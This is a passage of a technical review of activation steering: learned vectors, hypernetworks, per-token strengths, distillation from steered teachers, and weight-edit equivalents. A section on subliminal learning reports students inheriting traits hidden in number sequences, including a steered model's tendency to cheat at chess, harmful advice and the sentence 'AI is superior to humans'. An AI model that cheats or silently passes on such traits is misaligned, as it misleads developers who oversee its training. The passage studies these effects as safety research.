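| α = 0.6 | 91.0% | 5.2 | 86.5% | 5.4 |

At α = 0 the method adds nothing to the activations, yet accuracy on MATH-500 is 91.0%, the same as at α = 0.6 and 15 points above the baseline. The gain therefore cannot be credited to the vector. According to a note to the table, the model "still uses offline training data" at α = 0, but there is no explanation of how. Any effect of this data would be separate from the vector's.

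A mix-up of the two datasets in some runs would explain the pattern. The accuracies at α = 0 exactly match the baseline accuracies with the datasets swapped. The accuracy and the time per question both resemble the baseline for the same dataset only at α = 0.3, where the vector improves neither.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which have no such ablation, are mixed. With free-form prompts, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.8% on MATH-500 and from 54.0% to 51.4% on GSM8K. With JSON prompts, it rose from 5.0% to 16.0% on MATH-500 and from 60.0% to 68.8% on GSM8K. The method is faster than LatentSeek in all these cases, but so is any method that skips the search, including the baseline.

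### A vector predicted from the question

Even a good fixed vector cannot suit questions that call for different responses. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning to Steer* with LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. The model should refuse when a user asks for help with a crime, but suggest seeing a financial adviser when the user asks about savings.

The slow procedure computes a contrast vector for each question. The vector is like those in LoRRA's training targets, but it is computed from a desired and an undesired continuation chosen for that question. Choosing the pair requires knowing which continuations suit the question, and for questions about what an image contains, the pair includes the correct answer. The procedure therefore can't be used in normal operation.

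Learn to Steer trains a small network g to predict the vector z from h, the model's activation at the last token of the question. The main loss is regression on solved examples:

E‖z − g(h)‖²

The network reduces 4,096 numbers to 100 and expands them back to 4,096, using about 820,000 weights. In use, the method adds αg(h) to one layer's activations at every token of the response. Once the model has computed the training activations, fitting the network takes between 10 seconds and about a minute.

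For the safety experiments, Parekh and colleagues used 1,531 image questions and held out a random fifth for testing. Some questions were requests for help with harmful activities, and others were requests for legal, financial or medical advice. The first row of the table gives the share of responses that a classifier rated unsafe, averaged over a range of thresholds. The second row gives the share of advice questions for which the model referred the user to an expert.

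| | No steering | Average vector | Refusal vector | Learn to Steer | Vector from the right prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 27.6% | 16.1% | 8.9% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Referred to an expert | 25.0% | 32.9% | 27.6% | 39.5% | 38.2% |

A fixed vector built only from refusal prompts made the model about as safe as Learn to Steer did (the difference was not statistically significant, p = 0.75). Learn to Steer's advantage is that it also handles the advice questions, but the evidence for this is weak. The scores are consistent with a test set of only 76 advice questions, on which it would have beaten the average vector by five responses. The prediction task was also fairly easy, because there were only three pairs of prompts and vectors from the same pair were very similar, so the network mainly had to recognise the type of question.

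The second test, which asks whether a particular object is in an image, is harder because the right vector depends on the answer. The average vector lowered accuracy on all three question sets, while Learn to Steer raised it from 84.1% to 87.7% on the easiest set and from 77.0% to 79.2% on the hardest. Vectors computed with the correct answers reached 89.9% and 83.4%, so the network achieved 62% of the possible gain on the easiest set but only 34% on the hardest. As with CASAL's learned detector, a larger network might not close this gap, since the activation may not contain the missing information.

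The test questions were again a random fifth of the same data, so these results are weak evidence of how well the steering works on unfamiliar questions. Parekh and colleagues also had the steered model describe 500 images in detail rather than answer yes or no. Two measures of invented objects each fell by about one point, and Google's Gemini rated the steered description better 64% of the time.

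### A strength predicted for each token

Learn to Steer adds the same vector at every token of a response. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that the effect of a prompt varies widely from token to token. They generated responses with a prompt that asked for a trait, such as sycophancy, then ran the same text through the model without the prompt. The activations differed greatly at some tokens, such as sentence boundaries and places where the response could turn sycophantic, and hardly at all at others.

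Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), imitates this pattern. At each token it changes the activation a to

a + α · ReLU(w·a + b) · z

where z is a fixed direction for the trait, and w and b determine how strongly to push at this token. For activations of 4,096 numbers, this is 8,193 trained numbers per layer. In the simplest case, suppose a prompt shifts three tokens by 4, 0 and 0 along z. The best constant push is 4/3 at every token, which leaves a squared error of 10.7 out of the original 16. PSR can remove all of it if w distinguishes the first token from the other two.

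Heyman and Vandeputte tried two losses. One is the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produces, at the steered layer and all later ones. The other falls as the model gives the prompted response a higher probability. They mostly trained on responses in which the prompt had worked, so PSR can in principle become more reliable than the prompt.

The table gives their results on new questions, averaged over three models for personality traits and four for formatting instructions. The trait scores use the squared-error loss and compare methods at the same coherence as prompted responses. The formatting scores are accuracies and use the other loss, which worked better for formatting in most settings.

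| Method | Personality traits | Formatting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strength, one layer | 52.1 | 13.7% |
| PSR, one layer | 67.5 | 61.6% |
| Constant strength, all layers | 90.2 | 54.6% |
| PSR, all layers | 90.9 | 67.7% |
| Prompt | 86.3 | 71.7% |

Predicting the strength helps most when the method steers a single layer. It also helps more with formatting than with traits, perhaps because a format often requires something at particular places in the text. For traits, a constant push at all layers works almost as well. Heyman and Vandeputte compared activations and found that the effect of a constant push came to resemble the prompt's uneven pattern in later layers, so the model seems to make much of this adjustment itself.

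PSR uses one direction per layer, which is too little for some instructions. Five of the twelve types of formatting instruction take an argument, such as the number of sections to write, and PSR has no input for that argument. Each trait or instruction also needs its own training run, and the tests used new questions but no new traits. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions but cannot yet replace a full system prompt.

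### Interventions for concepts not seen in training

A hypernetwork can amortise these training runs too, as Doc-to-LoRA does for documents. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork that reads a description of a concept and outputs a steering vector. Its best version also reads the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, so it produces a different vector for each combination of concept and prompt. The loss is the steered model's next-token loss on example responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Training used about 16,000 concepts with 72 prompts each.

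Sun and colleagues tested 500 concepts from the training set and 500 new ones, always with new user prompts. A language model judged whether each response was fluent, expressed the concept and answered the prompt. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. The table also includes Heyman and Vandeputte's results for PSR on the same benchmark.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, trained concepts | Gemma 2 2B, new concepts | Gemma 2 9B, trained concepts | Gemma 2 9B, new concepts |
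|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained vector per concept | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | – | 1.120 | – |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer scored 14% to 18% lower on new concepts than on concepts it was trained on. It still did better than ReFT-r1, which trains a separate vector for each concept, but worse than prompting. The score on new concepts rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so adding more would help only slowly.

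This hypernetwork is not small. It starts as a copy of the steered model with some layers removed, and for Gemma 2 2B it ends up with almost exactly as many weights. Sun and colleagues estimate that one ReFT-r1 vector takes 666 trillion operations to train. For a hypernetwork trained on c concepts to reach the same loss on ten of them, the cost per concept in the same unit is about

87.7 + 1,521 e^(−0.0034c)

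HyperSteer and ReFT-r1 need the same training compute at about 280 concepts. With all 16,000, HyperSteer uses about an eighth as much compute per concept, but the whole run takes as much as training 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors. In use, HyperSteer has to run a second large network, whereas prompting adds only a few tokens and scores higher on new concepts. One argument for steering is that users can override prompts and models can stop following them, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether HyperSteer avoids these problems.

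HyperTransport, which Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, developed for image generators, has a much smaller hypernetwork of 5 to 6 million weights, about a thousandth of the generator's size. Its input is a description of a visual concept, such as "underwater" or the style of a painter, encoded by CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a shared space. Its output is a scale w and a shift b for each unit in the steered layers. With strength λ between 0 and 1, an activation a becomes

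(1 − λ)a + λ(wa + b)

The loss compares the steered activations with the generator's activations on prompts containing the concept. For each unit, it sorts both sets of values and averages the absolute differences. For example, steered values of 3, 1 and 2 and target values of 2, 4 and 3 become 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so the loss is 1. The network trains directly on this loss, so it doesn't need an intervention fitted beforehand for each training concept.

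Maiorca and colleagues trained HyperTransport on 610 concepts and tested it on 167 others. They compared it with LinEAS, which fits the same kind of intervention to each concept separately. With the DMD2 image generator, CLIP-based scores for how well the images showed a new concept were 0.280 for HyperTransport, 0.278 for LinEAS, 0.262 for prompting and 0.204 without steering. HyperTransport preserved the content of the original prompt slightly less well than LinEAS (0.416 against 0.431). It took 0.26 seconds per concept, compared with 936 seconds for LinEAS. Training the hypernetwork took about 64 processor-hours, so it saves computing time overall after about 250 concepts.

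HyperTransport expressed trained concepts more strongly than new ones, with a concept score of 0.295, but preserved the prompt less well, at 0.404. It therefore steers less strongly towards new concepts. With MiniLM, a text-only encoder, the concept score fell from 0.282 on trained concepts to 0.251 on new ones, while with CLIP encoders it fell by only about 0.02. Because CLIP also encodes images, a user can supply a reference picture instead of a description. This gave a concept score of 0.283, although training had used only text.

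Some of the test concepts may have closely resembled training concepts, because the full list includes pairs such as "lomographic" and "lomography" and was split at random. Maiorca and colleagues show that the test concepts lie at a wide range of distances from the training ones, but they report only average scores, so it is unclear how quickly performance falls with distance.

Human judges preferred HyperTransport's rendering of the concept to the one produced by prompting in 95 of the 135 comparisons where they chose one image. They chose both or neither in another 150 comparisons. In a separate rating, they found 54.7% of the prompted images faithful to the original request, but only 41.8% of HyperTransport's, so the stronger style came partly at the expense of content.

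### What each degree of adaptation costs

The table orders the methods by how closely the intervention follows the input, and ends with the full search.

| Method | What the intervention adapts to | Preparation | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized Latent Steering | Nothing, apart from a threshold that switches it on | Answers to 1,500 problems | One comparison per token |
| HyperTransport | The concept | About 64 processor-hours for all concepts | 0.08 to 0.26 seconds per new concept |
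| Learn to Steer | The question | Contrasting prompts for each training question, then up to about a minute of training | About 1.6 million operations per question |
| HyperSteer | The concept and the question | About 16,000 concepts with example responses | A second network of similar size to the model |
| PSR | Each token, in strength only | A training run per trait or instruction | About 16,000 operations per token and layer |
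| LatentSeek | Each question, by search | None | 1.3 to 9 times the normal answering time |

Finer adaptation can take little computation at run time. Even at all 32 layers of a model like Llama-3.1-8B, PSR would add about half a million operations per token, a tiny fraction of the model's own computation. Its main drawback is that every trait needs new training. Hypernetworks avoid this by training on hundreds or thousands of concepts at once. A hypernetwork that predicted PSR's w, b and z from a description would combine the two methods, giving a new concept its own direction and each token its own strength. Sun and colleagues suggest that hypernetworks could generate richer kinds of intervention than a single vector, but they have not tried it.

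## Steered models used as teachers

LoRRA and CASAL train a model to reproduce steered activations. Another way to get the effect of steering into the weights is to reproduce the steered model's output. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that runs with a steering vector v, and the student is a second copy that runs without it. Training minimises

E Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y<t ; v) ‖ pθ(· | x, y<t) )

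where p₀(· ; v) stands for the steered teacher's next-token probabilities and pθ for the student's. This is context distillation with a vector in place of the prompt.

### Matching outputs or matching activations

The output loss depends only on how steering changes the next-token probabilities. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, only the first affects the choice between two tokens, and the steering vector is v = (2, 3). A student whose activation shifts by (2, 0) gives the same probabilities as the teacher, so its KL loss is zero, but its squared distance from the steered activation is still 9. The student therefore needs no capacity to reproduce parts of the vector that don't affect predictions on the training text. Those parts may affect predictions on other inputs, though, and the loss doesn't train the student to reproduce them there.

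Output matching takes much more computation per token, because both models have to run all their layers. With a LoRA, the teacher's pass and the student's training pass together take about as much computation as three ordinary passes, and generating the text adds more. CASAL, which trains one layer on a single token per question, needs about 0.03 passes for that token. However, the output loss covers every token of the response, so it suits behaviour that develops over a long text, such as reasoning.

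Darshan Makwana's blog post *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* (2025) describes a small version of the method. Makwana steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a persona vector for "evil", had the steered model answer a set of questions, and trained an unsteered copy on its next-token probabilities for those answers. The post gives "evil" scores of 93.9 out of 100 for the steered teacher, 72.3 to 89.1 for students with LoRAs of increasing size, and 91.2 for a student with all its weights trained. It also describes the students as slightly more coherent than the teacher, but its table shows a slight fall in coherence for the best LoRA. The post explains the procedure clearly, but its numbers are hard to trust. Many of them, such as 23.456, 56.789 and 45.678, are digits in counting order, which real measurements would hardly ever produce, so they may be placeholders.

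### Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation

Makwana's student learns from text that the teacher wrote. In September 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation (ACSD), in which the student learns from its own text, as in on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). ACSD gives the teacher a steering vector instead of the reference solution used in OPSD.

To find the vector, the model attempts 512 mathematics problems four times each. Attempts that reach the right answer within a token budget, 8,192 tokens for the main model, form one group. Every other attempt goes into the second group, whether it was wrong, unfinished or correct but too long. Each token's activation h is scaled to length 1, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of these scaled activations over the two groups. The direction is

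d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

and the teacher replaces each activation at the chosen layer with

h + α‖h‖d

With α = 0.3, the shift is 30% as long as the activation itself.

The vector largely contrasts short solutions with long ones. On DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the paper's main model, the first group contained 914 attempts that were correct within the budget. The second contained 913 that were correct but longer and 221 that were wrong, so about 80% of it had the right answer.

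Lu and colleagues chose the layer and strength with a recovery test. They took attempts from the second group on 256 other problems, cut them off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had the model continue them with and without steering. Without steering, 26.6% of the continuations reached the right answer. With steering at layer 18 and α = 0.3, the best of 78 combinations, 66.0% did. Picking the best of so many settings exaggerates this 39-point gain, but only a little. Each continuation had a limit of 12,288 tokens, so steering may have helped partly by getting the model to finish in time.

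During training, the student answers a problem without steering, and both models compute next-token probabilities along its answer. The loss at each position is

Σ min{ p_T log(p_T / p_S), τ }

summed over the vocabulary, where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token and τ = 0.06. OPSD uses the same cap.

Taken literally, the cap limits the influence of single words but can also push the student away from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the student gives them 50% each. The first token contributes 0.53, which the cap reduces to 0.06, so small changes in the student's probability for it no longer affect its term. The second contributes −0.16, and the student can lower this further only by making the second token more likely, which moves it away from the teacher. If the code differentiates the formula as written, the student follows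 the teacher where they nearly agree and moves away from it where they differ strongly.

### Results, and a teacher worse than its student

The table gives average accuracy (%) over 12 attempts at each of 120 competition problems. The last column shows the base model with the teacher's steering applied throughout its answer.

| Model | Base | GRPO | OPSD | ACSD | Base, steered throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
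| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 43.1 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 62.4 |

ACSD improved on the base model by 2.2 to 4.7 points. Its lead over the best other method on each model was only 0.1 to 1.6 points, which may be noise. When Lu and colleagues recomputed the direction from 256 and from 128 problems, both directions nearly matched the original (cosine 0.95), yet the resulting students' scores differed by 1.7 points (70.4% and 72.1%).

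In programming, the ACSD student solved 51.0% of LiveCodeBench v6 problems on the first attempt and 70.9% within twelve attempts, while the base model solved 49.6% and 65.7%. OPSD solved 66.3% within twelve. Training took about as long for ACSD (60 GPU-hours) as for OPSD (62), but ACSD needed another 19 GPU-hours to sample the attempts and extract the vector, not counting the search for a layer and strength.

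The last column of the table directly compares the student with the teacher, and on the main model the student scores 46 points higher. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities at every position would behave exactly like the steered model and also score 25.6%. ACSD must therefore work because the student moves only part of the way towards the teacher. Such a poor solver makes a useful teacher probably in part because its errors cannot compound during training, since it only supplies next-token probabilities for text that the student is writing.

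ACSD is an odd case of amortisation because the steering makes answers worse or leaves them about the same, and only the trained model gives better answers.

The choice of steering direction matters. Students got worse as training went on when their teachers were steered with a random vector, with the coordinates of d shuffled, or with d reversed. A direction computed only from short and long correct attempts improved the student, though by less than the full method. A direction computed from right and wrong attempts of equal length helped at first, but the student later did worse than the base model. So most of the useful signal seems to concern how directly the model reaches an answer it can already find.

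Directions also transfer between datasets. When the training set was hard problems from a second collection, DeepMath, the original direction gave 70.1%, a direction computed from easy DeepMath problems gave 70.6%, and one computed from the hard problems themselves gave 71.0%. A direction computed from only 16 problems gave 70.8% with the original training set.

### Does steering help late in a long answer?

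Lu and colleagues suggest that ACSD does better than OPSD because a vector acts equally at every position, while the influence of a reference solution fades as the student's own text gets longer. They measured how strongly each teacher would change the student's output on 256 fixed answers. OPSD's updates were 97% as large as ACSD's in the first 2,000 tokens, 85% in the next 2,000 and 66% beyond 16,000.

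The fading is real, but it cannot explain the results in the table, because both methods trained on only the first 4,096 tokens of each answer. A separate, more relevant experiment varied this cut-off. ACSD improved on the base model at every length from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, whereas OPSD improved on it only at 4,000, and only early in training. Larger updates are also not necessarily better, particularly if the cap can reverse their direction.

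Where the student was expressing uncertainty, ACSD's updates made "probably" and "However" less likely and "wait" and "Actually" more likely. In final answers, they made "Therefore" and "Thus" more likely, while OPSD's updates made those words less likely.

### Steering a teacher that sees the solution

A steering vector can also correct the side effects of giving the teacher a reference solution. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, found that OPSD students picked up two bad habits from such a teacher. They cited a solution they had never seen, and the teacher discouraged them from rechecking uncertain steps. Chen and colleagues subtracted a vector for citing the reference from the teacher's activations and added one for reconsidering. Average accuracy on 90 competition problems was:

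| Model | Base | OPSD | OPSD, random vector | OPSD, steered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 63.9 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 63.3 |

Most of the steered teacher's benefit comes from undoing damage done by OPSD. On Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that cited an unseen solution rose from 13.6% to 66.7% with OPSD and was 13.1% with the steered teacher, but the steered teacher raised accuracy only 1.7 points above the base model's. OPSD did no such damage to the Qwen3 models in Lu's experiments. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high as Lu's and trained on twice as many tokens per answer, which may explain the difference.

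In one of their controls, prompting the teacher to recheck its steps and not mention the solution produced worse students than plain OPSD, so in this case the instructions did not reproduce the steering vector's effect. In another, steering the base model directly barely changed its accuracy, which agrees with Lu's results for the two Qwen3 models.

### What else the student may inherit

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model in its prompt that it loved owls and had it write number sequences. A student fine-tuned on the numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

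The effect depends on teacher and student being nearly the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's preference for cats from 2.0% to 67.7% by training it on numbers from a copy of itself. The same numbers changed the preference of other sizes of Qwen by less than four percentage points, and mostly by less than one. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises the theory of Cloud's group that a student that starts close enough to the teacher moves towards the teacher's traits whenever it learns to match the teacher's outputs. A student taught by a steered copy of itself always meets this condition.

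Three groups have tested steered teachers directly. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained vectors that made a model favour an animal or a whole sentence, such as "AI is superior to humans". On all four models tested, students trained on the steered model's number sequences acquired these biases more reliably than students of prompted teachers did, though they rarely produced the sentences themselves. The students' activations moved along the vector mainly at the layers where the teacher had been steered. Morgulis and Hewitt also tried to recover the vector by training a new one on the numbers alone. For the sentence about AI on a Qwen model, the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original, but for one other sentence it was only 0.16.

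Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors as well as meaningful ones, and the students learned both kinds. They attribute this to the teacher's vector also shifting the activations that produce the numbers. The student can reproduce the numbers by learning the same shift, which then also acts on prompts unrelated to numbers. A visible trait appeared only when the vector had a clear effect on ordinary prompts. The two groups disagree about whether the effect needs LoRA and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but both observed it with that combination, which ACSD uses.

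In the most worrying case, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) steered a model to cheat in a chess environment where cheating is the only way to win, then trained students on its next-token probabilities for 100,000 number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. Training on probabilities transfers more than training on sampled text does. In another of their experiments, with a fine-tuned teacher, a student trained on probabilities for unrelated text partly learned an arbitrary mathematical function, while one trained on the text alone learned only the answer format.

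The transfer can still occur when the student writes its own text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used teachers fine-tuned to give harmful advice, which they gave in 83.3% of test answers. After on-policy distillation on harmless prompts, Llama-3.1-8B students gave harmful answers 67.2% of the time, up from 6.7%. When the training prompts were mathematics problems, the figure was 24.5%. In a similar experiment on another model, filtering out the student's harmful responses before each update made no difference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), about 5,000 of the student's own samples were enough to pass on an animal preference, fewer than the 6,400 used in ACSD's main runs.

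These experiments measured the trait the teacher was meant to have. Nobody seems to have tested whether a student also inherits a steering vector's side effects, such as the change in age bias caused by steering with Anthropic's gender-bias feature. Lu and colleagues tested their students only on mathematics and programming, and Chen and colleagues only on mathematics and reasoning habits. Reading the training text would probably not reveal such a side effect, since even number sequences can pass on a tendency to cheat. But developers who steer their own teacher can test the steered model for safety before any student learns from it.

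## How far weights can replace steering, and how long the change lasts

Training a student on a steered teacher takes tens of GPU-hours. Some kinds of steering can instead be added to a model's weights by arithmetic, without training or loss of accuracy, but changes to the weights can only approximate other kinds.

### Vectors, biases and rank-one changes

The last step of a layer multiplies a list of intermediate values z by a matrix W. In many networks it also adds a fixed vector b, called a bias. Adding a steering vector to the output gives

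Wz + b + αv = Wz + (b + αv)

so changing the bias to b + αv has exactly the same effect on every input. Llama models have no biases in these layers, so someone would have to add one and run the model with software that accepts it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write that a constant vector cannot be absorbed into weights. This is true of the weight matrices but not of a bias. A bias does act at every token, so it can't reproduce steering that applies only to the response or only above some threshold.

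A rank-one change adds a matrix of the form uaᵀ, where u and a are vectors:

(W + uaᵀ)z = Wz + (a·z)u

A rank-one LoRA adds a fixed direction u, scaled by a strength a·z that depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes it as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. The best change to CASAL's last matrix also has this form, with a as the detector.

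A two-dimensional example shows the difference. If W leaves its input unchanged, u = (2, 0) and a = (0, ½), the rank-one change moves each input along the first coordinate by an amount equal to its second coordinate.

| Input | After adding the constant vector (1, 0) | After the rank-one change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (3, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

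The average shift is the same in both columns, but only the middle input gets the same result in both. The two changes would move an input of (1, −2) in opposite directions. They would give the same result for every input only if the second coordinate were always 1.

Another kind of steering scales whatever the activation already has along a direction d of length 1. It also has an exact counterpart, because scaling the output of a matrix is the same as scaling the matrix:

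W + c·ddᵀW

With d = (1, 0) and c = ½, scaling changes an output of (4, 2) to (6, 2) but leaves (0, 2) unchanged. Scaling can therefore strengthen or weaken a feature only if the output already contains it.

Steering with a learned strength for each token, like Heyman and Vandeputte's PSR, is harder to build into the weights. PSR adds ReLU(w·a + b)z, which a single extra neuron could compute with w as its input weights, b as its bias and z as its output weights. The match could be exact in a network of ordinary ReLU neurons, but current language models mostly use gated neurons and normalise their inputs, so it would be approximate in them.

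### Choosing which components to edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the scaling formula with a separate strength for every attention head and every feed-forward neuron. For each component they compute g, the cosine between the steering vector and the component's average output. Components with a small g get no edit, and the rest get an edit of size

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / r

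where the threshold t and the divisor r come from two settings. With t = 0.2 and r = 0.3, for instance, a component with g = 0.5 gets an edit of size 1, one with g = −0.3 gets −0.33, and one with g = 0.1 gets none. The procedure needs some model responses to compute the vector and the averages, and a small search over settings, but no gradient training.

These weight edits were compared with three run-time methods on resisting attacks, preferring true answers and shortening reasoning, with two models for each task. When performance on other tasks was matched, the edits beat the best run-time method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length. On Mistral 7B, one of the two safety models, steering with one vector at one layer did about as well as the edits.

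These gains must come from choosing components individually, not from moving the change into the weights. Each edit is linear, so software could apply the same scaling to the same components at run time and get the same outputs, though editing the weights is more convenient. Similarly, much of CASAL's advantage over CAA may come from its detector.

### Turning a weight change back into a vector

The conversion also works in the other direction, approximately. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start with a trained LoRA and multiply it by a strength s. For small s, the activation h on input x is close to

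h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s

with the derivative taken at s = 0. The derivative is a vector in activation space, but it differs from input to input, so they average it over a dataset and use the average as the steering vector. In the example above, the derivatives for the three inputs are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and their average is the constant vector (1, 0).

This introduces two errors. The activation may not change in a straight line as s grows, and the resulting error is at most ½Ms², where M measures how sharply it can curve. Halving the strength cuts this bound to a quarter. The other error comes from replacing each input's derivative with the average. Its mean square is at most

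L²Q²/2

where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the dataset and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input. In the example, L² = 5 and Q = 1, so the bound is 2.5, while the actual mean squared error is 2/3. The bound is loose, but it gives the right warning: a constant vector is a poor substitute when inputs are varied and the weight change treats them differently.

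Kunda and colleagues tested the method on three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They trained a LoRA for each style on about 10,000 examples, then asked for one, two or all three styles at once and used classifiers to check the responses. Steering at a single layer with vectors from the LoRAs produced the requested styles 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for the best of five existing steering methods.

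The vectors did less well as a replacement for the weights they came from. The table shows how often the requested styles appeared when the LoRAs were added together and when vectors replaced them at every layer.

| Model | LoRAs in the weights | Vectors at all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% |

Analogies account for much of the loss. On Mistral, they appeared in 77.5% of responses with the LoRAs and 0.3% with the vectors. An analogy has to fit the question, so producing one may need changes that depend on the question. But Qwen kept most of its analogies (82.8% with the LoRAs and 69.8% with the vectors), so this can't be true of every model. Kunda and colleagues also developed a way of combining LoRAs that keeps the curvature and the variation between inputs small. It raised the all-layer result to 81.2%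 on Qwen and by less than three points on the other two models.

### Where a vector can match fine-tuning

Which weight changes steering can imitate depends on where it is applied. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares three places in a transformer layer, assuming small changes. A shift in activations before the feed-forward part cannot imitate changes to that part's last matrix. A shift just after it can, but cannot imitate changes to attention. The best place is the end of the layer, after its output has been added to the residual stream, because a shift there affects everything the layer passes on.

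Even there, steering and fine-tuning can do different things. Suppose a layer outputs x + ReLU(x), where x is the layer's input and ReLU(x) is what the feed-forward part adds. The target output is the absolute value of x, so inputs of 1 and −1 should both give 1.

- Fine-tuning the output weight gives x + k·ReLU(x). An input of −1 always gives −1, whatever k is.
- Steering that scales the layer's output gives m(x + ReLU(x)). An input of 1 needs m = ½, and an input of −1 needs m = −1.
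- Doing both gives m(x + k·ReLU(x)), which is exactly right with m = −1 and k = −2.

A constant vector fails too, since it would have to add 2 to one output and subtract 1 from the other.

In their main experiments, Adila and colleagues trained small matrices that shift each activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself. On average over six reasoning benchmarks, this method scored within a point of full fine-tuning. They also trained one constant vector per layer, which is more relevant to the question of biases. These vectors had at most 0.003% as many parameters as the model and scored about 1.5 to 5 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The gap also varied by task. On Llama-3.1-8B the vectors matched fine-tuning at working out what a pronoun refers to, but on Qwen3-4B they scored 65.3% on nested list calculations, compared with 77.1% for fine-tuning.

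Combining both kinds of change gives more expressive power, but this made little practical difference. Combined training beat every alternative in only three of nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points.

### Reinforcement learning reproduced by constant vectors

Image generators provide the most surprising evidence of how much constant vectors can do. Diffusion transformers make a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and developers often use reinforcement learning to improve them, for example at rendering the words a user asked for. Those words differ in every prompt, so the improvement might seem to need changes that depend on the input.

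Meral and colleagues took six image models that others had improved in this way, froze the original version of each and added trained vectors after its layers. The vectors were the same for every prompt, image position and random starting point. The researchers trained the vectors to match the improved model's predictions, without using the reward. The vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the improvement on the image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models.

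Trained vectors recovered 94.4% of the gain in rendering text and 95.9% of the gain in getting the right objects into the picture. Vectors made by averaging the difference in activations between the improved and original models, which is close to the usual method for making steering vectors, recovered only 21.5% and 12.2%. So when a difference-of-means vector fails, a better constant vector may still exist.

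A constant shift can have different effects on different inputs because the rest of the network is not linear. In attention, each image token divides its attention between text and image. Adding a constant vector to the text tokens' keys multiplies the odds of attending to text by a factor that depends on the image token's query. If an image token gives 20% of its attention to text, a factor of 3 raises that to 43%, while a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged. Meral and colleagues confirmed on one model that this route matters. When image tokens attended to the unsteered model's representation of the text, only 20.5% of the vectors' gain in rendering text remained.

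The vectors did worse when training had taught a model something new. For models fine-tuned on pictures of six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly steers a generator towards what it can already do. The vectors also reproduced side effects. On one model, reinforcement learning had roughly halved the variety of images for the same prompt, and the vectors did the same.

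There is less evidence on language models. Meral and colleagues cite work by Sinii and colleagues in which vectors trained with a mathematics reward matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning. A blog post, *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, describes training Qwen3-8B to answer questions about activations. Constant vectors with about 295,000 parameters in total performed nearly as well as a LoRA roughly 600 times larger on one test but fell well short on another.

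### Whether brevity survives further training

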